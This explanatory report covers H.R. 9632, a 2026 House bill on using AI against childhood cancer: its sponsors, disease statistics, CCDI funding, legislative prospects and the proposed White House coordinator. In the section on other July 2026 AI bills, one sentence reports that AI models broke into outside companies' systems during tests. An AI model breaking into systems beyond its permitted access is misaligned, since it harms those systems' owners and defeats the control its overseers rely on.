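# The AI for Kids with Cancer Act (H.R. 9632)

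## The bill, its sponsors and the problem it addresses

The Accelerating Innovation (AI) for Kids with Cancer Act (H.R. 9632) is a bill in the United States House of Representatives on using artificial intelligence (AI) against childhood cancer. Representative Michael McCaul introduced it on 9 July 2026, and the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill would have the President appoint a Coordinator of AI Innovation to coordinate federal work in this area. It would also authorize $100 million a year for five years to speed up AI work at the Childhood Cancer Data Initiative (CCDI), a data-sharing programme of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency that funds and conducts cancer research. The Secretary of Health and Human Services would have to work towards final standards for using patient data with AI, and to report to Congress within 180 days of enactment.

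The official record, U.S. Congress' *Accelerating Innovation (AI) for Kids with Cancer Act* (2026), lists the bill's date, sponsors and committee. It also gives the long title, which describes the purpose as better coordination of federal efforts to "utilize advance [sic] technologies, such as AI". The $100 million and the 180 days come from the full text posted by McCaul's office, a draft of the *Accelerating Innovation (AI) for Kids with Cancer Act* (2026) stamped 8 July, the day before introduction. The draft's short and long titles match the official record, and the Coordinator and the health-records provision also appear in a news report on the introduced bill, Ripon Advance's *McCaul, Kelly propose bipartisan AI for Kids with Cancer Act*. Wording can change between a draft and the printed bill, so the introduced version on govinfo, the government's publishing site, is the better source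 for quotations.

### The sponsors

McCaul is a Republican from Texas. His two cosponsors are Ami Bera, a Democrat from California and a physician, and Mike Kelly, a Republican from Pennsylvania. All three co-chair the Congressional Childhood Cancer Caucus, which McCaul says he founded 17 years ago. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), a scientific society, credits members of the caucus with helping to expand data collection on childhood cancer over the past decade, in a passage that Children's Cancer Cause's *AACR Releases Inaugural Pediatric Cancer Progress Report* reproduces.

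This Kelly is a member of the House. He is easy to confuse with Mark Kelly, the Democratic senator from Arizona, who has no part in the bill. The bill is bipartisan only because of Bera, the only Democrat among its sponsors. Ripon Advance's headline calls the bill bipartisan but names only McCaul and Kelly, so readers who don't find Bera in the text may assume that Kelly is the senator.

The sponsors' offices use different names for the bill. Rep. Michael McCaul's office announced it as the "Accelerating Innovation (AI) for Kids Act" in *McCaul Introduces Legislation to Accelerate Breakthroughs in Pediatric Cancer by Leveraging AI* (2026). In the same release, Rep. Ami Bera and Rep. Kelly call it the "Accelerating Innovation in Medicine for Kids with Cancer Act". Both names also appear in the release from Bera's office, *Rep. Bera Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Accelerate Breakthroughs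 in Pediatric Cancer* (2026). Both releases quote Bera as hoping to strengthen the "Childhood Kelly Data Initiative", an error for the Childhood Cancer Data Initiative (CCDI). The bill number, H.R. 9632, is the safest search term.

### Childhood cancer in the United States

*Cancer Statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026), the American Cancer Society's yearly report, projects that doctors will diagnose cancer in about 9,680 American children under 15 and 5,660 adolescents aged 15 to 19 in 2026. It projects about 1,090 deaths from cancer in the younger group and 730 in the older. The two groups account for less than 1% of the 2.1 million new cancers projected nationwide, but cancer kills more American children past infancy than any other disease (National Cancer Institute, *How common is cancer in children and adolescents?*).

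Most of these patients survive. Children's Cancer Cause's *Childhood Cancer Facts and Figures* puts five-year survival at 86% for children and 88% for adolescents diagnosed between 2016 and 2022, up from 58% and 68% in the mid-1970s. These are relative survival rates, which compare patients with children who do not have cancer to adjust for deaths from other causes. Better leukaemia survival accounts for much of the gain. Siegel and colleagues put five-year survival for children with leukaemia at 50% in the mid-1970s and 89% for diagnoses in 2015–2021, and attribute much of the resulting fall in deaths to better use of existing chemotherapy drugs.

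The average conceals a very wide spread. The rates below are five-year relative survival for diagnoses in 2015–2021, from Siegel and colleagues.

| Cancer | Ages 0–14 | Ages 15–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Hodgkin lymphoma | 99% | 98% |
| Lymphoid leukaemia | 92% | 77% |
| Ewing tumour and related bone sarcomas | 80% | 68% |
| Liver tumours | 79% | 53% |
| Malignant brain and nervous system tumours | 74% | 78% |
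| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 70% | 70% |
| Rhabdomyosarcoma (a soft tissue cancer) | 67% | 52% |
| Osteosarcoma (a bone cancer) | 66% | 62% |

Even these rows are averages over quite different diseases. Diffuse intrinsic pontine glioma (DIPG), a tumour of the brainstem, has a five-year survival rate of 2.2%, according to AACR's *Pediatric Cancer Trends in the United States*, and a median survival of 11 months, according to Children's Cancer Cause. Brain and spinal cord tumours now kill more American children than leukaemia does. *The Childhood Cancer Report*, from Alex's Lemonade Stand Foundation, lists 520 deaths from these tumours in 2024 and 400 from leukaemia.

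Progress has also slowed. AACR calculates that overall survival has risen by only about 0.5% a year since 2000, and that the death rate from childhood brain and nervous system tumours has risen by nearly 8% since 2010. Over roughly the same period, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved four new treatments for those tumours and more than 45 for advanced lung cancer, a disease of adults.

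Chemotherapy and radiation can also damage children's growing bodies, and some of the damage appears only decades later. Siegel and colleagues cite one long-running study in which nearly one in six survivors had a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, by age 50, against fewer than 1% of a comparison group. Other survivors live with infertility, hearing loss, poor memory or a second cancer. Estimates of how many survivors are affected vary widely. AACR estimates that 60% to more than 90% have at least one chronic condition. Children's Cancer Cause cites a study in which 96% had a severe, disabling, life-threatening or fatal condition by 50, while the National Cancer Institute reports such an outcome or death in more than half of patients treated between 1970 and 1986.

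People who are now 50 were treated decades ago, and doctors have since cut doses of radiation and chemotherapy for many patients. Children's Cancer Cause notes that survivors of standard-risk acute lymphoblastic leukaemia who received the gentler regimens of the 1990s had a later risk of death from ill health close to that of the general population. The worst figures therefore probably overstate what a child diagnosed today will face, but they still explain why the bill lists "treatment toxicity" among the things AI should help to predict. More than 521,000 survivors of childhood cancer were living in the United States in 2022. A doctor who could tell in advance which children need the full dose and which would do as well on less could spare many future patients the same harm.

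### Why rarity scatters the data

Every childhood cancer is rare by NCI's definition, which is fewer than 15 cases per 100,000 people a year. There are 12 major types and over 200 subtypes, so 15,000 patients a year divide into very small groups. Alex's Lemonade Stand Foundation counts 258 liver tumours and 199 retinoblastomas (a cancer of the eye) among American children and adolescents in 2023. If 200 hospitals shared those cases equally, each would see about one case of each cancer a year.

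A hospital cannot learn much from one patient a year. It keeps that child's data in its own records system, partly in fixed fields such as blood counts and partly in doctors' notes and scans, and the hospital treating the next such child may store the same facts in another form. Specialists in childhood cancer recognised this problem early and responded by working together. More than 90% of young American patients receive care at a centre affiliated with the Children's Oncology Group, an NCI-supported network that runs clinical trials. Some questions require patients from more than one country. Pediatric MATCH, a trial that AACR cites as an example, involved around 200 hospitals and cancer centres in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia.

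AI could help with both paperwork and research. Software can pull facts out of free text, convert records to a common format and search them for patients who fit a trial, all of which takes people a great deal of time. A program that learns from genes, scans and treatment histories together might also find patterns that no doctor could spot in a handful of cases, such as an early sign that a tumour will resist a drug. The draft bill covers both uses, including consolidating data "from multiple sources for AI-ready analysis" and finding new biomarkers, which are measurable signs in the body that help doctors diagnose a disease or choose a treatment.

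The case for the clerical job is the stronger of the two. The rarity of childhood cancers is a reason to want AI, but it also limits what AI can do, because a program that learns from examples does worst when it has few of them, and a pattern found in 40 children may be due to chance. Pooling the records has to come first, and pooling has worked well in this field. AACR attributes the major advances of past decades to clinical research by cooperative groups of hospitals. Better data would only indirectly ease some of the obstacles AACR lists to research on rare childhood tumours, such as a lack of laboratory models and weak interest from drug companies. Children's Cancer Cause counts 122 new cancer therapies approved between 2016 and 2025, four of which were originally designed for children.

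### The data initiative and the executive order

The federal government already has a programme for pooling data, the CCDI, which NCI began in 2019 after President Trump used that year's State of the Union address to ask Congress for $500 million over ten years for childhood cancer research. Its task is to collect, connect and share data on cancer in children, adolescents and young adults, so that researchers can study patients from many hospitals at once. It also produces new data through its Molecular Characterization Initiative, which started in 2022 and gives eligible patients free genetic testing of their tumours. More than 10,000 patients had enrolled by July 2026. H.R. 9632 would build on the CCDI rather than set up a rival programme.

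The bill also grew out of Executive Order 14355 of 30 September 2025, in which Trump directed federal agencies to apply AI to childhood cancer, and it takes much of its wording from the order. *White House marks Childhood Cancer Awareness Month with research and AI pledge* (2026), a staff report on the news site Fingerlakes1.com, describes Trump's renewed promise to use AI to speed research and identify possible treatments but mentions no new programme.

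McCaul says the bill "codifies and builds on" the order. Any president can revoke an executive order, but once its content is codified, or written into law, only Congress can repeal it.

McCaul argues that technology has "radically expanded the frontiers of healthcare" since he founded the caucus and that the country owes children the benefit of it. Kelly wants Congress to look for new ways "not only to treat cancer, but to defeat cancer". Bera, whose reasons are closest to the text of the bill, expects better design of clinical trials, easier access to them, more personalized treatment and a stronger CCDI. As is normal in a press release, none of the three cites a case in which AI has lengthened a child's life or gives a number by which to judge the bill later. The evidence for their hopes has to come from elsewhere, and it differs greatly between the bill's tasks.

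Two weeks before the bill was introduced, Chief Healthcare Executive published a viewpoint article making a similar case, *Pediatric cancer is finally seeing policy progress* (2026). It describes a field short of investment and infrastructure, and counts the growing push for better data and AI, along with measures in the 2026 federal spending package, as signs of momentum.

### Authorization and appropriation

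The bill's best-known figure, $100 million a year, is easy to misread because Congress normally handles spending in two steps. An authorization is a law that sets up a programme or permits spending on it, often up to a stated amount. An appropriation is a separate law that provides the money, usually for one fiscal year at a time. Different committees write the two kinds of law, and an appropriation can provide less than the authorized amount, or nothing.

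H.R. 9632 authorizes funding but does not appropriate it. The draft has two authorizations, both for fiscal years 2027 to 2031. One allows $100 million a year for the CCDI work, or $500 million in all. The other allows "such funds as may be necessary" for everything else, including the Coordinator's post and the work on health records.

Congress could therefore pass the bill unchanged and still give the CCDI no extra money. It has funded the CCDI each year without this bill and could increase that funding without it. An authorization gives supporters a figure in law that they can cite to the appropriations committees each year. The bill had not become law when fiscal 2027, the first of the five years, began on 1 October 2026.

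## Getting the bill through Congress

The latest recorded action on H.R. 9632 is its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 9 July 2026, the first step towards becoming law. The bill-tracking site Policy Soup showed no votes on it as of 25 August, and Congress's official record held only the introduced version as of 9 September. That version names two cosponsors, Bera and Kelly. Congress.gov, the official tracking site, lists any later cosponsors and newer action. There was no sign of a Senate version as of 6 December 2026.

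Policy Soup's estimate of the bill's likelihood of passage, 60 out of 100, looks far too high. Policy Soup cites the bill's narrow, technical content and its appeal to both parties, but most bills die in committee without a vote. Kids v Cancer, an advocacy group that has lobbied for childhood cancer bills for years, says only 2% of all bills become law. The Next Web's *Cure cancer, cage the chatbots* (2026) predicts that almost none of the AI bills introduced around the same time as H.R. 9632 will pass.

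### The steps that remain

The Energy and Commerce Committee has to act first. Its chair decides which bills get a hearing and which go to a markup, a meeting where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House. No rule requires the chair to take up a bill, no matter how many members support it.

House leaders then decide whether to schedule a vote. For bills with little opposition, they usually choose a fast procedure called suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of the members voting instead of a simple majority. A short bill with sponsors from both parties is a good candidate for this procedure.

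The Senate must pass the same text. It also has a fast route, unanimous consent, under which a bill passes if no senator objects. Senate leaders can still bring the bill up in the ordinary way if someone does, but that can take days of floor time and usually 60 votes to end debate, and leaders seldom spend that time on a small health bill. A Senate companion, a matching bill with its own sponsors, isn't required, but it would give the text advocates in the Senate, where H.R. 9632 appears to have none. Under the draft, the health secretary's report would go to two Senate committees: Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions; and Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Sponsors of a companion would probably come from one of them.

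Finally, the President signs or vetoes the bill. A veto seems unlikely while Trump is in office, since the bill would write much of his executive order into law.

Congress can also skip most of these steps by adding a small bill's text to a large one that has to pass, such as a spending bill.

### The deadline of 3 January 2027

Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A committee vote, or even passage by the House, would not carry over to the next Congress.

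That leaves H.R. 9632 about four weeks, starting in early December, to pass. Its only realistic chance is to be added to a spending bill, since government funding runs out on 11 December. Negotiators add health provisions to such bills, but they tend to choose ones that committees have already examined, and there is no record of Energy and Commerce or any other committee examining this one.

Reintroducing the bill would be easy. A member of the new House would file the text again, and the bill would get a new number and committee referral. Every cosponsor would have to sign on again. The sponsors would also want to change the dates, because the authorization starts with fiscal year 2027, which will be more than a quarter over when the new Congress meets.

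McCaul announced on 14 September 2025 that he would not run again (Roll Call, 2025), and he will leave after 11 terms. He plans to serve out his current term and then look for a "new challenge" in national security and foreign policy, according to CBS News' *Texas Republican Rep. Michael McCaul announces he will not seek reelection*. The bill will therefore need a new lead sponsor, and the childhood cancer caucus will lose its founder.

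The new sponsor will also face a House that has switched to Democratic control. Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 seats in November, their largest majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). The majority party picks the committee chairs and controls the floor schedule, so a Democrat will decide whether Energy and Commerce takes up the bill. CBS News' *Democrats retake House majority after 4 years* (2026) predicts a clash with the Trump administration over oversight and legislation, which could hurt a bill that codifies a Trump order. A Democratic lead sponsor would help, and Bera is the obvious choice if he returns.

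Party control may matter less for childhood cancer bills than for most legislation. The House has passed McCaul's best-known bill on the disease under both Democratic and Republican majorities. That bill's history is the closest guide to what H.R. 9632 faces.

### A precedent: the Give Kids a Chance Act

Adults with cancer often join trials that combine several new drugs, while children usually get trials of one new drug at a time. The Give Kids a Chance Act was originally meant to change this by letting the FDA require companies to study certain drug combinations in children. The House, then controlled by Democrats, first passed it in the 117th Congress (2021–2022). According to Kids v Cancer's *Original Give Kids a Chance Act*, it passed as part of a larger bill renewing the fees that drug companies pay the FDA. The Senate removed it, along with almost every other addition to the bill.

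McCaul and his allies tried again in the 118th Congress, when Republicans held the House. The new version, H.R. 3433, also renewed the priority review voucher programme. Under this programme, a company that develops a drug for a rare childhood disease can earn a voucher for faster FDA review of another, more profitable drug. The Energy and Commerce Committee and the full House approved the bill unanimously. It had 235 cosponsors, according to Kids v Cancer's *Give Kids a Chance Act of 2025*.

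In December 2024 congressional leaders put the Act into the health section of a stopgap bill to fund the government. Kids v Cancer's *Give Kids a Chance Act, S 932, HR 1262* describes what followed. The package collapsed three hours before the scheduled vote, after Elon Musk attacked it on social media, and Congress passed a much shorter bill without the Act. Late on 20 December, the Senate tried to pass H.R. 3433 on its own by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The bill died, and Congress had let the voucher programme expire.

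McCaul started over on 12 February 2025 by introducing H.R. 1262. In March the House left it out of another stopgap spending bill. Supporters hoped for a committee markup in April but didn't get one, and the bill did not qualify for that year's budget reconciliation bill. The committee approved it on 17 September, seven months after its introduction, according to Congress Docket's *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act*. At the same pace, H.R. 9632 would reach that stage in February 2027, a month after the present Congress ends.

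The House passed H.R. 1262 unanimously on 1 December 2025. By then, according to Ripon Advance's *McCaul's pediatric cancer bill passes House*, it had 313 cosponsors, more than two-thirds of the House. The Act was now named after Mikaela Naylon, a teenager who had lobbied members of Congress in person during treatment for osteosarcoma. McCaul told Fox News that she came to Washington even though radiation and chemotherapy had left her very sick. She died in October 2025, aged 16.

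One senator again stopped the bill, this time Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, who said he had no objection to the bill itself. He wanted to add money for community health centres, which he said was part of the deal that Musk's posts had wrecked a year earlier. Casiano (2026), in *Cancer-stricken children urge Bernie Sanders to back life-saving pediatric healthcare bill*, reported on 16 January that the bill was still stuck. Nancy Goodman, who runs Kids v Cancer and lost a son to a brain tumour, called it "the easiest bill that one can ever imagine".

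The Act became law within weeks, when the President signed the February 2026 spending package that included it and ended a government shutdown. By then, the House had approved versions of the Act in three successive Congresses. The advocacy group Children's Cancer Cause calls the law the most influential childhood cancer legislation in a decade in *Signed into Law*.

### Year-end packages and the limits of support

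Almost nobody in Congress opposed the Give Kids a Chance Act, but it took three Congresses to pass. A large majority was enough to pass it in the House, but the fast route in the Senate required unanimous consent. Senators Paul and Sanders are at opposite ends of the political spectrum. Sanders blocked the bill because its popularity made it useful for bargaining, and more cosponsors would not have changed that.

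A spending package avoids the problem. A senator who dislikes one provision, or wants to add another, has to hold up the whole package, and the leaders who want it passed will set aside floor time for it. But a small provision then depends on unrelated disputes. The Act failed in December 2024 and succeeded in February 2026 for reasons that had little to do with children with cancer.

H.R. 9632 starts from a weaker position than the Give Kids a Chance Act (H.R. 1262). It has two recorded cosponsors, compared with 313 for H.R. 1262. Supporters of H.R. 1262 could also say that it cost taxpayers nothing, while H.R. 9632 authorizes $500 million for the CCDI alone. Congress had a reason to act quickly on H.R. 1262 because the voucher programme had expired. There is no similar pressure to pass H.R. 9632, because the CCDI would continue without it.

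The older bill also had extensive lobbying behind it. Wilson reports in *Blood Cancer United-championed pediatrics policies pass Congress* that the patient group's volunteers held nearly 350 meetings with congressional offices at one series of events, in support of several childhood cancer measures, including that bill. Kids v Cancer lists 13 hospitals and eight research consortiums that endorsed it. H.R. 9632 would need some of those groups to make it a priority, and they have other priorities too. After the February victory, Children's Cancer Cause named four: research funding for 2027, a bill for cancer survivors, affordable health care, and the next renewal of the FDA fee law.

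A reintroduced bill may have its best chance as part of the fee law. Congress renews that law every five years, the current version expires in September 2027, and the same House committee writes it. Children's Cancer Cause is already preparing childhood cancer provisions to add. But a White House coordinator and a data programme have little to do with drug fees, and the Senate could remove such additions, as it did in 2022.

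This account is based on a single bill, which eventually passed. Many other bills with less support never got far enough for a senator to object.

### Other AI bills of July 2026

H.R. 9632 also competes for attention with many other AI bills. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens that members introduced that month. Some promote the use of AI, as H.R. 9632 does, and others restrict it.

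| Bill | What it would do | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| FARM AI Act (H.R. 9686) | Increase access to AI through Department of Agriculture programmes | Promotes |
| Expanding AI Voices Act (S. 5050) | Support AI research through partnerships at certain universities and other institutions | Promotes |
| People-First Chatbot Act (H.R. 9619) | Ban companies from training chatbots on children's chat logs, and require monthly safety assessments | Restricts |
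| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Create federal oversight of how companies develop and release the most advanced AI | Restricts |

Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced the chatbot bill on the same day that McCaul introduced H.R. 9632, according to *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans' Privacy* (2026), from Foushee's office. Both bills concern children and their data. A member could consistently vote for both, because helping hospitals share tumour data for research is different from training a commercial chatbot on a child's conversations, and H.R. 9632 itself requires that patients or their representatives control their health information. The Next Web, however, sees a contradiction in Congress wanting to speed up AI and restrain it at the same time, and doubts that it can be resolved.

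The more practical conflict is over committee time, since the FRONTIER Act was also pending in Energy and Commerce in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. That bill has six sponsors from both parties and deals with risks that dominated the news in July, after AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside companies' systems during tests. A chair with time for only one major AI bill would have good reason to choose the FRONTIER Act.

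A small bill can still get through a busy committee. On 1 July, the Ways and Means Committee voted 40–0 for the AI Tax Integrity Act (H.R. 9501), which would have the Treasury test AI as a tool against identity theft and false refund claims. Like H.R. 9632, it would have the government use AI for a purpose that hardly anyone opposes.

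## Finding the money

Subsection (f) of the U.S. Congress draft contains both of the bill's authorizations. The open-ended one covers everything in the bill, while the other authorizes $100 million a year only "to carry out subsection (b)", the part on the CCDI.

### What the $100 million could pay for

Subsection (b) gives the Coordinator a single duty, to "identify opportunities to accelerate the progress of AI-driven solutions" at the CCDI. It lists examples of such opportunities, including consolidating data from several sources and predicting how patients will respond to treatment, but doesn't instruct NCI or anyone else to act on them. Taken literally, the bill would authorize $100 million a year for a White House appointee to identify opportunities.

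The sponsors almost certainly intend the money for the CCDI itself. They gave the paragraph the heading "CCDI", and compiling a list would not cost $100 million a year. A government lawyer could also argue that the wording covers pilot studies, because finding out whether an AI tool would speed up a trial means testing it. That argument is weaker for the most expensive work, such as sequencing thousands of tumours or running a data platform for years.

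In practice, the wording of the later spending law would matter more. Agencies may spend money only on the purposes for which Congress appropriated it. Congress gives NCI one large sum for cancer research, and the appropriations committees name amounts for a few programmes, including the CCDI, in a statement that accompanies the law. If Congress handled the new $100 million the same way, NCI could spend it on research under the general powers it already has. If Congress copied the bill and appropriated money "to carry out subsection (b)", the narrow wording would apply. It would also be unclear who should get the money, because the bill gives the duty to the Coordinator, but NCI runs the CCDI. A one-line amendment in committee, authorizing the money for NCI to run and expand the CCDI, would remove both problems.

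The draft also does not specify whether the $100 million would be added to the CCDI's existing funding. Paragraph (2) of subsection (f) begins "In addition to", but that refers to the open-ended authorization in paragraph (1). Many federal grant laws require new money to "supplement, not supplant" existing funds, but this draft has no such clause. Appropriators could therefore give the CCDI $100 million in total and comply fully with the bill. Whether that would be an increase depends on the CCDI's current budget, for which official documents give two different figures.

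### From $50 million to $100 million

Trump asked in 2019 for $500 million over ten years, and Congress has provided $50 million a year since fiscal 2020. On 30 September 2025, the day Trump signed the executive order, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that the budget would double to $100 million. The National Cancer Institute's announcement, *HHS Doubles AI-Backed Childhood Cancer Research Funding*, says the money is for stronger data and for private-sector partners who would apply AI to the disease, but does not identify where it would come from. Fiscal 2025 ended that night, and Congress had not yet passed a spending law for 2026.

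HHS did not necessarily need an appropriation that mentioned $100 million, because the appropriations committees usually set a minimum for a programme such as the CCDI, and NCI can add to it from the rest of its budget.

Sources conflict on how much Congress then provided for 2026. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network (ACS CAN), the society's lobbying arm, lists $50 million for the CCDI among its gains in the final law. In a letter of 23 February 2026, the Alliance for Childhood Cancer (2026), a coalition of patient groups, hospitals and scientific societies, asked the House for $100 million in 2027, "matching the total funding level provided by Congress in FY26 and the Executive Order". This wording suggests that Congress had provided $100 million, but in the same sentence the Alliance calls $100 million "a $50 million increase", which would make no sense if Congress had already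 provided that much.

The official explanatory statement for the 2026 law, on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website, sets aside "no less than $50,000,000" for the CCDI, including at least $750,000 to enhance the Molecular Characterization Initiative, the tumour-testing programme. ACS CAN's figure is therefore right, although NCI was free to spend more. The $100 million in the Alliance's letter, which ACS CAN also signed, probably combines Congress's $50 million with the administration's extra $50 million.

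The National Cancer Institute (NCI) lists $100 million for 2026 under the heading "FY 2026 Enacted" in its *Congressional Justification FY 2027*, which explains the President's budget request to Congress. Despite the heading, Congress required only half of that amount. The administration appears to have added the other half to carry out its promise of September 2025.

The extra $50 million came out of NCI's general budget, since the table includes the whole $100 million in the institute's total. That total rose by about $123 million between 2025 and 2026, so the CCDI's increase would account for roughly two-fifths of the growth. The table doesn't show which other programmes got less as a result, because NCI drew it up before settling the 2026 amounts for most areas of research.

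The table also doesn't show that NCI spent the money, because it gives a budget for a fiscal year that still had months to run. It is unclear how much of the second $50 million had reached researchers or contractors by the end of that year, on 30 September 2026. The 2028 budget justification should help, because it will probably include a final figure for 2026, as the current one does for 2025.

If the CCDI's actual budget is now $100 million a year, appropriators could leave it unchanged by treating the bill's $100 million as the total. If they treated the bill's money as an addition, the CCDI would have $200 million a year, or $150 million if NCI went back to the $50 million minimum.

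### The figures for 2027

The administration again requested $100 million for the CCDI for 2027. The bill the House Appropriations Committee approved in June 2026 would provide $60 million, according to Children's Cancer Cause's *FY2027 Research Funding Update*. The *Update* describes this as $10 million more than in 2026, which is correct relative to the $50 million minimum Congress set, but it is $40 million less than the $100 million in NCI's table. If the final law again sets only a minimum, NCI could keep the CCDI at $100 million, but it would have to take the other $40 million from other cancer research.

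The committee had also proposed an increase the year before, to $55 million, according to Children's Cancer Cause's *Appropriations Watch*, but the final law went back to $50 million. The table compares each figure with the bill's $100 million.

| Fiscal year | Figure | CCDI funding | Short of $100 million by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Final budget | $50 million | $50 million |
| 2026 | President's request | $50 million | $50 million |
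| 2026 | House committee's bill | $55 million | $45 million |
| 2026 | Minimum set by Congress | $50 million | $50 million |
| 2026 | NCI's budget table | $100 million | Nothing |
| 2027 | President's request | $100 million | Nothing |
| 2027 | House committee's bill | $60 million | $40 million |

The House figure for 2027 is far from becoming law. The committee approved the bill on a party-line vote, which made its prospects on the House floor uncertain, according to the Association for Clinical and Translational Science's *News from the Hill* (2026). According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), the bill would also cut total spending on labour, health and education by 3%. The CCDI's increase is therefore part of a package that many Democrats oppose.

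A dispute over total spending delayed the Senate's work until the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text on 16 November. Any Senate figure for the CCDI would be in the NCI section of the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. Under a rule in the statement's opening pages, each agency would have to send the committees an operating plan within 45 days of the law's enactment. The plan would give an amount for every programme that has a dollar figure in the law or the committees' reports, which would make the CCDI's budget easier to follow.

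On 1 September, the House passed the stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December (ACS CAN, 2026). According to the Association of American Cancer Institutes (AACI, 2026), Congress can either finish the 2027 bills before then or extend current funding into the new year. It had done neither by 6 December. An extension would normally keep the 2026 terms, which require NCI to spend at least $50 million on the CCDI and allow it to spend more. It would also leave the final figure to a new Congress in which Democrats will control both chambers (AACI, 2026).

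Even an appropriation doesn't guarantee that the money will be spent. In October 2026, Trump moved to cancel $810 million that Congress had already appropriated, targeting HHS, according to The Cancer Letter's *Trump targets HHS in $810M appropriations clawback* (2026). Tracking the CCDI's money therefore means checking what NCI awarded as well as what Congress passed.

### The increase beside the cuts

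The main objection to the doubling is that the same administration proposed cutting far more from cancer research than it added to the CCDI. Its 2026 budget request would have cut the National Cancer Institute (NCI) by $2.69 billion, or 37.3%, while leaving the CCDI at $50 million, according to the institute's budget justification. The proposed cut was 54 times the extra $50 million HHS announced four months later. The cut would also have hurt the CCDI indirectly, because the initiative collects data from patients and laboratories that other NCI grants support.

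Congress rejected the proposed cuts. Its final 2026 law gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NCI's parent agency, $415 million more than in 2025. According to a Senate Appropriations Committee summary, the law rejected a "catastrophic 40% cut" to NIH and included $128 million in new money for cancer research. The administration did not propose cutting NCI again in its 2027 request, which would raise the institute's budget by 0.1%, less than inflation, to $7.35 billion.

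Some of the damage did not depend on Congress. At a Senate hearing on 30 April 2025, Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, accused the administration of cancelling childhood cancer research and said the country would suffer for it "for a century". His office's release, *Trump Administration's Cancelation of Childhood Cancer Research Will Cost Children's Lives*, does not give the number of cancelled grants or name a children's trial that stopped. The only patient Ossoff described whose trial was interrupted was a mother of three with advanced colorectal cancer. His speech is good evidence of how angry the cuts made people, but it doesn't include enough detail to show how much childhood cancer research they stopped.

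The Pediatric Brain Tumor Consortium was a federally funded network for research on brain tumours, the cancers that kill the most American children. In August 2025, weeks before it doubled the CCDI's budget, the administration announced that it would stop supporting the network. PBS News interviewed a doctor and the head of a family foundation about the loss in *Federal funding cuts to pediatric brain cancer research ‘taking away hope’* (2025), and the headline reflects the families' view.

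NCI is moving early trials of this kind to its Pediatric Early Phase Clinical Trials Network, so the decision does not end federal trials for children with brain tumours. The House committee still addressed the decision in the report on its 2027 bill. According to Children's Cancer Cause, the committee encouraged NCI to look for ways to continue the trials in the consortium's pipeline, analyse its "highly valuable imaging" and keep supporting trials of immunotherapy, which uses the immune system against tumours. It also asked for an update on the move in the 2028 budget justification.

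The objection matters particularly for an AI programme because the software needs scans to learn from. A trial network produces scans and treatment records from children with very rare tumours, all collected to a common plan. More money for the CCDI would help researchers share and analyse such data, but it would not replace a network that produces them. In its letter, the Alliance for Childhood Cancer raises a similar objection to an administration policy that stops American scientists from passing grant money to partners abroad, because trials in rare childhood cancers often need patients from several countries.

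NIH used to pay for most multi-year projects one year at a time. In 2025 it began to pay for many of them entirely up front, which takes more of a single year's budget per project, and ACS CAN says this led to 20% fewer new grants. In the 2026 agreement, Congress limited the practice and directed NIH to fund as many new awards as it could. The administration wants to continue up-front funding in 2027, when NCI would make 1,186 new and renewed research awards for $1.9 billion, compared with 1,242 for $731 million in 2026. Some of this is a matter of timing, because a project paid for in full needs no more money later, but in the meantime fewer researchers get a grant.

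The administration argues that NCI can support more science without a larger budget if universities and hospitals take less of it for overheads. These "indirect costs" include buildings, power and administrative staff. Institutions negotiate their rates with the government. The administration wants to cap the rates at 15% of direct costs, and many are well above that. NCI's 2027 request relies on the cap to add $269 million to research project grants while keeping the CCDI at $100 million. It would also cut research centres by $161 million (26%) and cooperative clinical research by $26 million (8%). NCI attributes these cuts largely to lower overheads.

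This argument has some merit, since money spent on administration doesn't pay for experiments. But a hospital that runs a children's trial still needs a building and staff to handle safety and privacy rules, and would have to pay for them some other way. Congress sided with the hospitals for 2026. The agreement calls these payments "essential for supporting research" and bars NIH from changing how it applies the negotiated rates, though it says the system could be more transparent. Unless Congress drops that ban, the savings assumed in the 2027 request won't exist, and the CCDI's $100 million will have to compete with everything else in an almost flat budget.

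NCI would also have fewer people to manage the larger programme. Its workforce fell from the equivalent of 3,298 full-time staff in 2024 to a planned 2,702 in 2026, an 18% drop, and the 2027 request would remove another 24 posts.

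## Appointing a coordinator and reporting to Congress

Under subsection (a), H.R. 9632 would require the President to consult the health secretary and then appoint "an individual or entity" to coordinate federal efforts to use AI and other advanced technologies against childhood cancer. The appointee would become the Coordinator of AI Innovation and join the White House Domestic Policy Council.

The word "entity" could mean an office, an agency or a committee, which gives the President broad discretion. A president who liked the current arrangement could comply with the law and change almost nothing by giving the title to NCI, or to the commission that already has the job under the 2025 executive order.

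### The Domestic Policy Council

The council coordinates the President's domestic policies, much as the National Security Council does for defence and foreign affairs. President Clinton set it up with the executive order *Establishment of the Domestic Policy Council* (1993). The President chairs it, and the other members include the Vice President, most of the cabinet and several White House aides. The council also coordinates advice to the President and monitors whether agencies carry out the President's policies.

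Clinton's order also requires agencies to give the council the information and help it requests, as far as the law allows. This may be the most useful benefit of having a seat, since the bill gives the Coordinator no right to demand anything from an agency. But only the President, or the aide who runs the council's staff on the President's behalf, can call a meeting, so a seat doesn't guarantee that the members will discuss childhood cancer.

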